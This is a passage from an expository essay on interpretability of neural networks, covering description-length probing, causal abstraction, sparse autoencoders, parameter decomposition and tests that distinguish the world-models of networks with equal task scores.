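Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Layer 0 represents each word without context, and layers 1 and 2 also use the surrounding words. The text had about 950,000 words and 45 possible tags, so listing each word's tag without compression would take more than 5 million bits.

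| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.75 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer, and description length ranked the real and random tags correctly for all ten, while accuracy did so for only two. A variational code led to the same conclusions. It also removes units that a probe doesn't need, which shows how large a probe each set of tags requires. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the layer 0 probe kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones.

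The last column also shows that these numbers measure how easily a probe can read information, not whether the information is present. Each word has the same random tag in every row, but the code for the tags grows from 302,000 to 717,000 bits because the word is harder to identify from the higher layers.

The comparison with an untrained network gives a less clear result. In a second experiment, with about two million words, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. Encoding the real tags took 462,000 bits with layer 0, 294,000 with the random layer 1 and 192,000 with the trained layer 1. So 168,000 of the 270,000 bits saved by going from layer 0 to the trained layer 1 don't depend on training the upper layers. Even random layers mix in information about neighbouring words, which helps the probe. At layer 2, on the task of deciding whether two phrases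 refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network, but the prequential code was shorter for the trained one.

### Mine and yours, black and white

The best-known probing results about world-models come from the game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT to produce legal moves. They trained probes to read from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the network's activations, did poorly, but non-linear probes were highly accurate. They also used the non-linear probes to alter the internal states to represent a different board, and in some situations the network's moves changed to match that board.

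A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well after all if they label each square from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The network linearly encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

A short calculation shows why the vocabulary matters. For a square with a piece on it, let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The piece's colour is c = mt, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose that the network stores m and t but not their product. A linear probe can compute am + bt + k, with fixed a, b and k. Its outputs for (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2k, as do its outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1).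 But the correct values of c add up to 2 for the first pair and −2 for the second, so no choice of a, b and k works. A probe that can multiply two numbers can compute c from m and t.

The black/white and mine/yours vocabularies describe the same board. The definition "black means mine on black's turn and yours on white's turn" translates between them, and has the same form as that of "grue". To report each square as black or white, we can put this definition into W once for all 64 squares and keep the linear probe. So the first linear probes failed because they lacked this definition, even though the network had a simple representation of the board.

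There are also reasons other than length to prefer one vocabulary for Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" can apply the same rule on every turn. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also controlled the network's moves by adding simple vectors, defined in these terms, to its internal state. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a change that affects the moves must involve something the network uses.

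Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. They report up to 99% accuracy with an unsupervised method. Since that method doesn't learn from labelled boards, it is less likely that the decoder supplied the board itself. The similarity between the models is weaker evidence that the board is in the networks, because all the models learned from the same kind of data.

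### Any algorithm in any network

Intervention tests seem to offer a way to tell whether a decoded world-model is in the network or in the decoder. According to the theory of *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if changes to the network's internal state have the effects that the algorithm predicts. In the usual test, an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on two inputs. In one run, they replace the part of the internal state that the map assigns to one of the algorithm's variables with the same part from the other run. Then they check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

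Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test excludes almost nothing if the map can be any reversible function of each layer. Given a network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes them agree under every interchange intervention. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, like texts or digital images;
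- two different inputs never lead to the same internal state at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, with at least one left over per layer;
- the network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for an untrained transformer, the usual architecture of language models, if we ignore rounding errors. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

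The second assumption makes the network's internal state work like Chalmers's input memory. Because the input can be recovered from the internal state, a map can compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables and store it in a separate slot. After a swap, the slots may hold a combination that no input produces. By the third assumption, there is an internal state from which the network gives the algorithm's output for this combination, and the map can send the combination to that state. To select the state, the map must use information about what the algorithm would output.

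The theorem doesn't ensure that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones, which were reversible neural networks. In one task, a small network received four items and had to decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately matched the first layers much better than the third. With non-linear maps, it matched all the layers almost perfectly, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. An algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed near 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps not being powerful enough.

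Non-linear maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. For the small network, the match exceeded 80% before the network had any training. Another experiment used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task, but they are more worrying in practice. An untrained network hasn't learned the task, so training the map must have supplied the solution.

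### Would a limit on the map's length help?

The Pythia experiments give some support to counting the map's bits. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers worked perfectly only later in training. We would expect this if training moves part of the solution from the map into the network. But the number of layers only roughly indicates the number of bits, and Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

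Requiring a map to be linear doesn't limit its description length in the same way. A rotation of a layer with 1,024 units has 523,776 adjustable parameters, while multiplying m by t is non-linear but takes very few bits to describe. In some cases, even the linear maps matched the algorithm more often than the Pythia model got the task right, so they may also have learned part of the task.

A short map can also connect algorithms that work differently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which connects current disputes about neural networks with the older arguments about rocks, gives an example. A circuit with four binary inputs first records whether inputs 1 and 2 match and whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and then outputs 1 if the two records are equal. Another circuit also records whether inputs 1 and 2 match, but it computes the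 final answer directly from all four inputs and then copies it to the output. It never records whether inputs 3 and 4 match, but they match exactly when its two stored values are equal, so one comparison is enough to translate between the circuits. If we choose the interventions to fit this translation, every change also has matching effects in both circuits. A length limit can't exclude a map this short. It helps only when the map would have to supply a long computation.

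The limit also depends on the code for maps. Suppose an engineer adds a fixed, reversible scrambling step after one layer of the Othello network and undoes it just before the next, so the network's outputs stay the same. Between the two steps, the board becomes much harder to read in a code that gives short names to linear maps, but not in a code that has unscrambling as a basic operation. One could even design a code that gives any chosen map a one-bit name, as on U_bad.

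A large difference in description length is less likely to disappear under a different code, because the invariance theorem limits how much the shortest description can change between codes. For ELMo's layer 1, the gap between real and random tags is 419,000 bits. If the figures for both are close to the shortest possible, a new code could eliminate that gap only if the translators between the two codes totaled at least 419,000 bits.

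One could try to choose the code based on how the network itself processes activations. Each layer starts by forming weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so a linear map reads what the next layer could read in a single step. This is a better reason to favour linear maps than their convenience for researchers. But a network may use a variable only after several more layers of non-linear processing, and then we have to decide how many of those layers count as reading the variable and how many as computing it.

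*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead researchers by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researchers are looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a map makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't show that the real variable is missing, since the network may represent it non-linearly.

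Other researchers would restrict the proposed algorithm. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a reply to Sutter and colleagues, suggests taking hypotheses from established linguistic rules, such as vowel harmony, instead of searching through arbitrary mappings. This makes W less arbitrary, but a powerful map could still compute vowel harmony for a network that doesn't compute it.

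Geiger and colleagues think researchers should approach these questions through generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues have some evidence that this helps. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names. This kind of test excludes maps that only memorise, but not maps that contain the algorithm. For example, it excludes a table of the rock's states from 12:00 to 12:07, because the table gives no state for 12:08. But the maps for untrained Pythia models also worked on new sentences, as long as the names were familiar, and a map that recovers the moves of an Othello game and applies the rules would give the right board for every new game.

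## Does the shortest explanation of a network describe its mechanism?

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to all 12,656 division problems modulo 113. "It divides" is by far the shortest explanation of its answers, but the network contains only a table. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, therefore want short explanations of a network's activations or weights as well as its outputs. Some of their methods search for whichever parts give the shortest description, without starting from a proposed algorithm. This reduces the risk that the algorithm the researchers hoped to find comes from their interpretation map rather than from the network.

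### The bits in an activation

A sparse autoencoder, the tool Kirchner used to find candidate concepts in GPT-2, represents a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Researchers usually train it to reconstruct the activations well with as few vectors as possible, which favours ever larger dictionaries. In the extreme case, the dictionary contains a vector for every possible activation, so one vector is always enough, but the dictionary merely repeats the data.

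Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace this goal with description length. Alice sends Bob the dictionary once. For each token, she then sends the active entries and their strengths. If L₀ of the D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

A larger dictionary usually lowers L₀, but it takes more bits to name each entry. The table compares three ways of sending the activations of one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits per number.

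| Method | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all 768 activations | – | – | 5,376 |
| Published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | about 2^1999 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure multiplies 7 by log₂ D instead of adding the two. With the sum corrected, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing. Storing its dictionary at 7 bits per number takes another 134 million bits, which is about what the autoencoder saves over the first row in 34,000 tokens.

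Ayonrinde and colleagues tested which dictionary size this rule selects by training autoencoders of different sizes on the handwritten digits of MNIST and comparing those with the same reconstruction error. Large dictionaries with few active entries contained nearly whole digits, while small ones with many active entries contained tiny fragments. The shortest code came from a dictionary in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes are a sensible vocabulary for digits, but these autoencoders were trained on images rather than on a network's activations, so the experiment can't show whether the shortest code describes a network's mechanism.

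Large dictionaries also tend to split features, for example into dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose features A and B each occur at 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-entry version always has fewer active entries on average, so optimizing for sparsity always favors it. Minimizing description length, measured here as the bits needed to specify which entries are active, favors it only if A and B occur together often enough.

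| Tokens with both A and B | Active entries, two-entry version | Active entries, three-entry version | Bits, two-entry version | Bits, three-entry version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

This rule is clear, but its result depends on the texts as well as the network. If we run the same network on texts in which A and B occur together more often, the shortest dictionary gains an entry for "both", although no weight has changed.

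Besides compression, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each decoder entry separately and then add up the explanations. A decoder that combined its entries in complicated ways might give a shorter code, but nobody could understand one entry without considering all the others. The requirement still allows hierarchies, in which "bird" can be active only when "animal" is.

### Dividing up the weights

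A dictionary of activations describes the results of a computation, but not how the weights produce them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up the weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, or *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent has a read direction and a write direction. It adds the write direction to the output in proportion to how strongly the incoming activations point in the read direction. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 entries, but each of its subcomponents takes only 1,536 numbers to specify. A leftover matrix makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

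Only a few subcomponents should matter at any one token. A second network estimates the *causal importance* g of each subcomponent at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. If g is 0, removing it completely or partly should leave the output unchanged. In general, the method may set its strength to

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. The method chooses many values of r, runs the altered network, and measures how far its predictions move from the original ones. It picks some of the values at random. An adversary, which is an optimiser that tries to do as much damage as possible, picks the others.

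The output must stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts one removes. If the test only removed them all together, a lookup table could pass it. For each text in the data, one could invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that text, and mark only that set as important there. This explanation uses one part per text and reproduces every output, but it has nothing to do with the network's own algorithm. It fails the stricter test because the sets invented for other texts can be left on and spoil the output. The stricter test also catches pairs of parts that cancel each other, which one can remove together but not separately.

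Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the output under random removals;
- the change in the output under adversarial removals;
- the total causal importance, so that few subcomponents matter at each token;
- a penalty on subcomponents that matter often;
- the size of the leftover matrix.

The fourth term is about s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that matters at s tokens. It is about 9,970 for one subcomponent that matters at 1,000 tokens, and about 8,970 in total for two that matter at 500 tokens each, so it favors separating unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues chose it mostly by trial and error, but they give an argument for it from information theory. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers causes a small error each time the subcomponent matters, so the more often it matters, the more precisely one has to state its numbers to keep the total error below a fixed limit.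 If the error grows with the square of the rounding, a subcomponent that matters four times as often needs one more binary digit per number. As with the learning coefficient, only the precision that affects what the network does is counted.

### How well the parts explain the network

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. On new text, the original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together, without the leftover, had a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So these subcomponents omit a good deal of what the model learned after that point.

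The adversary can also do a lot of damage. After it had searched for harmful removals for 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, although the adversary could only weaken parts that the method had marked as at least partly unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they don't know how much is enough. They don't want complete robustness, because a network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise. The noise normally cancels out, but an adversary can remove just the circuits whose noise is negative.

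The network that estimates causal importance is a possible source of error. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model has, and it reads the whole text, including words that come after the token in question. The count of 205 parts per token doesn't include this network. A selector that large could encode information about the right output in its choice of parts, much as a flexible map can supply an algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues note that if they trained the selected parts alone to reproduce the output, the match would be almost perfect but uninformative. They use random and adversarial removals to guard against this.

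Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subcomponents with transcoders, which are wide, sparse layers that imitate a network's own layers. Transcoders trained the standard way, to reproduce the activations at each layer, had a higher loss than the subcomponents for the same number of active parts. The subcomponents lost this advantage when the researchers trained the transcoders on the model's final output instead. In one such comparison, the transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and the subcomponents by 0.42.

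But the more accurate transcoders were less faithful. Some were trained on clean activations from the original model, and others on activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When the researchers swapped the two conditions, the increase in loss became 3 to 20 times larger. The transcoders trained with errors had learned to compensate for them, which the original network never has to do. The subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

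The results of a feature-splitting test were another reason to prefer the subcomponents. When the number of available subcomponents was increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all of their entries.

An editing experiment also gave some direct evidence that a subcomponent does what it seems to do. The subcomponent responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. When the researchers changed its write direction by hand, the model tended to complete emoticons with an "o", for a surprised face. However, they had picked an easy example, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects.

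Bushnaq and colleagues call their bit count "merely a proxy measure". They want a short description of the computation, but they minimise the description of the weights it uses. A few weights can take part in a complicated computation. Similarly, Rule 30 fits in 8 bits, but Finzi and colleagues' networks couldn't predict its results many steps ahead. In the language model, the 205 active subcomponents also interact at the non-linear steps between matrices, and a list of them doesn't describe those interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody has a principled, general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

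The number of mechanisms also depends on a setting. A mechanism can span several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by minimising

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i matters and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the cost of naming a group and the second is the cost of describing what it contains. Take two equally common subcomponents among 1,024 groups. If each matters in half of the cases in which the other does, merging them shortens the description only when α is below about 5. If they coincide in 90% of cases, the threshold is about 45. With α = 10, the second pair is one mechanism and the first is two. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups.

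### Short for the machine and short for the reader

Gauderis and colleagues, who look for the least complex explanation whose errors stay below a limit, divide complexity into two parts. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to describe the parts of a decomposition and the wiring between them. *Interpretation complexity* is the number of bits a person needs to connect those parts to concepts he or she already has. Their parsimony criterion compares a decomposition M with a finer one, M′, that computes the same function. M′ gives the shorter explanation overall if and only if

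L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M),

so the bits saved on the parts must at least cover the extra bits for the reader.

They illustrate the left side with a linear classifier that has 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. Written as a single matrix, the classifier has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits. A second version compresses the first 32 inputs into four hidden numbers, which feed both an animal part and a colour part, and takes 1,824 bits. In a third version, which takes 1,744 bits, the colour part no longer receives the hidden numbers. Removing that connection saves 80 bits and makes the two tasks easier to tell apart, so it satisfies the criterion.

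By the same count, there is an even shorter version. Since the classifier is linear, we can merge the four hidden numbers into the animal part, which then takes its 32 inputs directly. This leaves 128 weights and takes 1,136 bits. It computes the same function, but if the network does calculate four hidden numbers, the shortest description omits a step of the mechanism. To keep that step, we have to require the description to match the network's intermediate states, even if that takes more bits.

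The right side of the criterion is harder to calculate because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of parts people tend to understand, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks decompositions in order of how well people understand them, every reduction in bits is guaranteed to give a better explanation. This is correct, but the condition assumes most of what we would like to know. They also discuss the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Their proofs don't depend on this conjecture, and if it fails for some network, they expect the search for a shorter description in such a code to fail too.

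### Shorter proofs

An explanation is easier to check if it has to support a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Lawrence Chan and colleagues used knowledge of a network's internals to prove limits on its errors. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' summary, a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs.

Suppose a network takes four numbers from 1 to 100 and should output the largest. We can prove that it does by running it on all 100 million inputs, without understanding how it works. But if one part of the network always favours the larger of any two numbers, and another part copies the favoured number to the output, we can check the first claim on the 10,000 pairs of numbers and the second on the 100 single numbers, then combine the results into a proof.

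This method has an advantage over a bit count. If an explanation includes a false claim, such as that some part copies a number, the proof fails, however short the explanation is. But proof lengths are comparable only when the proofs establish the same limit, because proving that "at least 0% of the answers are correct" takes no work. Two valid proofs can also use different facts about the same network, so a short proof shows that its premises are true but not that they are the whole mechanism.

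### Many explanations that fit

A network may have more than one faithful explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With a single output, such a network has 18 connections, so there are only 262,144 ways to choose which to keep and which to delete.

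The researchers tried both of the usual strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs on their own, and interpreted each circuit's units as logical operations. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for units that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, each in several different places. So a perfect match on this kind of test can fail to identify the algorithm, even without the powerful non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

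A smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. For inputs a and b, its first unit computes a + b. Its second unit computes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first unit minus twice the second.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can interpret the first unit as "a or b", where 0 means false and 1 and 2 mean true, and the second unit as "a and b". The network then computes "a or b, but not both". We can also interpret the first unit as XOR, where 1 means true and 0 and 2 mean false, and the output as a copy of it. In a language with a word for XOR, the second interpretation is shorter, and it fits all four inputs. But it implies that the second unit is irrelevant, and removing that unit changes the output for two 1s from 0 to 2. This single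 intervention rules out the shorter explanation. By contrast, in the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, different explanations were consistent with every intervention in the test.

Length could serve as a tie-breaker between explanations, but the result would again depend on the choice of language. XOR can be written as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". If the basic operations are "and", "or" and "not", the first formula takes four operations and the second takes five. If they are "or" and "and not", the first still takes four, but the second takes three. Length also gives no reason to prefer one of two equally large groups of units when the same algorithm fits both.

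Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Others are to adopt stricter criteria or to require that several kinds of evidence support the same explanation. Philosophers of science often accept more than one explanation of the same thing, but usually because the explanations serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and level of detail fixed, so their explanations compete.

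Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in their much larger network. They repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The read and write directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the standard way reached 0.61 to 0.81, although they were no more faithful to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has many equally good decompositions and no single true set of mechanisms. In that case, two networks that work the same way could have very different short explanations, since even one network's explanation changes noticeably from run to run.

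## What shows that two networks with equal scores hold different world-models?

One network can have several equally good explanations, so finding different explanations for two networks doesn't show that the networks differ. To show that they do, we need a test on which the networks themselves get different results. If they score equally well on the task they learned, the test has to change something, such as their weights, the length of the continuations or the task.

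### Two ways to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks learned to answer every question correctly.

Both networks place the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock face, but use them differently. The standard network follows the *clock* algorithm, which adds the two angles and so has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The network with fixed attention follows the *pizza* algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which line through the centre it lies on. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8. Both midpoints are on the line from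 2 to 8, and both sums equal 4 modulo 12. 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

Zhong and colleagues used three tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- *Gradient symmetricity.* The pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint, so moving the first number slightly has the same effect on the scores of the possible answers as moving the second. On a scale where 1 means identical directions of change, the pizza network averaged 0.99 and the clock network 0.33.
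- *Distance irrelevance.* For inputs a and b, the clock algorithm gives the answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The pizza algorithm multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the correct answer scores poorly when a and b are nearly opposite. A measure that runs from 0, when the distance between the inputs fully determines the correct answer's score, to 1 was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.
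- *Circle isolation.* The networks use several circles with different spacings. When the researchers kept only one, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to 33%, and it failed completely at certain distances between a and b. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. As the researchers gradually restored attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp point. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles.

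These tests show that the two networks compute differently, but not that they hold different world-models, since they agree on all 3,481 sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) even argues that clock and pizza networks run the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups with different spacings together identify the answer. Whether the two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail we include when describing it.

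### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. The image therefore shows the network's output for every possible input.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people picked images they liked and the software mutated the networks that had drawn them. After many generations, one line of networks produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with an equivalent architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull using ordinary gradient descent, and the two images look identical.

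Because each unit's activation is also an image, the researchers could see how each network builds the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units represent features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can raise or lower the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits one regularity into separate pieces, and *entangled*, because each piece also affects unrelated features.

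The trained network might be just as orderly in a different coordinate system, so the researchers also looked at combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained network's skull still did not.

This is strong evidence that identical outputs can come from very different internals, but weaker evidence about how common fractured representations are. Picbreeder's users repeatedly chose among mutated networks, which probably favoured networks whose mutations still drew recognisable things. Ordinary training has no such pressure, but large language models also learn far more than one picture. Kumar and colleagues also give a larger example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every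 time. They note that such errors are harder to find in newer models, and that a network can be fractured without making any.

The two skull networks assign the same colour to every pixel, so they have the same content in the sense that they describe the image identically. They differ in what happens when someone changes them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under interventions.

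### Different routes to the same intersection

In the next case, the networks do have different world-models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows that predicting legal moves can require very little information about the game. In its simplified version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but its move is legal in over 99% of board states.

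Vafa and colleagues base a better test on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Any two different states differ in which continuations they allow, but the shortest continuation that distinguishes them may be long, so the test compares whole continuations. For *compression*, they take two histories that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For *distinction*, they take two histories that lead to different states and measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces.

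They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. One was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. For the last column of the table, the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection decoded by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes with detours |
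|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with noise | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% |

The networks are indistinguishable in the first column and differ little on the probe, but they differ clearly on the detours. Even the random-walk network often failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. The map the researchers drew from its directions contained streets with impossible orientations. They also added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes are not just occasional slips.

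The scores depend on a threshold, because Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network that has learned shortest routes may correctly give a legal turn a probability below 1% because no shortest route takes it. This could affect the distinction scores, but it doesn't explain the poor compression, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination is the same however one got there.

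### Orbits without a law of gravity

Another way to compare world-models is to see what a network learns easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, using the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system. Its force predictions for the other positions were inaccurate.

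To find out what law the network was following, the researchers fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. In one of them, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so it doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

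*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins are neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't represent an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up.

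Liu and colleagues found that what linear probes could read from a network depended on how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, the probes recovered the parameters of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The two did not have equal scores, however, because the Keplerian network predicted orbits better.

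The probes also don't show that the networks' world-models contradict each other. All of Liu and colleagues' planets orbit the same sun, so the planet's current position, which both networks receive, determines the force. The probes measure how directly each network encodes the force, not whether the information is there. Elliptical orbits around a single sun also follow from Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better on unfamiliar kinds of motion.

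### Evidence that networks converge

Other researchers have found that successful networks resemble each other. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studies transformers that learn to predict random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols produced so far, and these probabilities are the observer's *belief state*. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. In one such process, Mess3, the possible points form a fractal, and a linear projection of the transformer's activations closely reproduced it.

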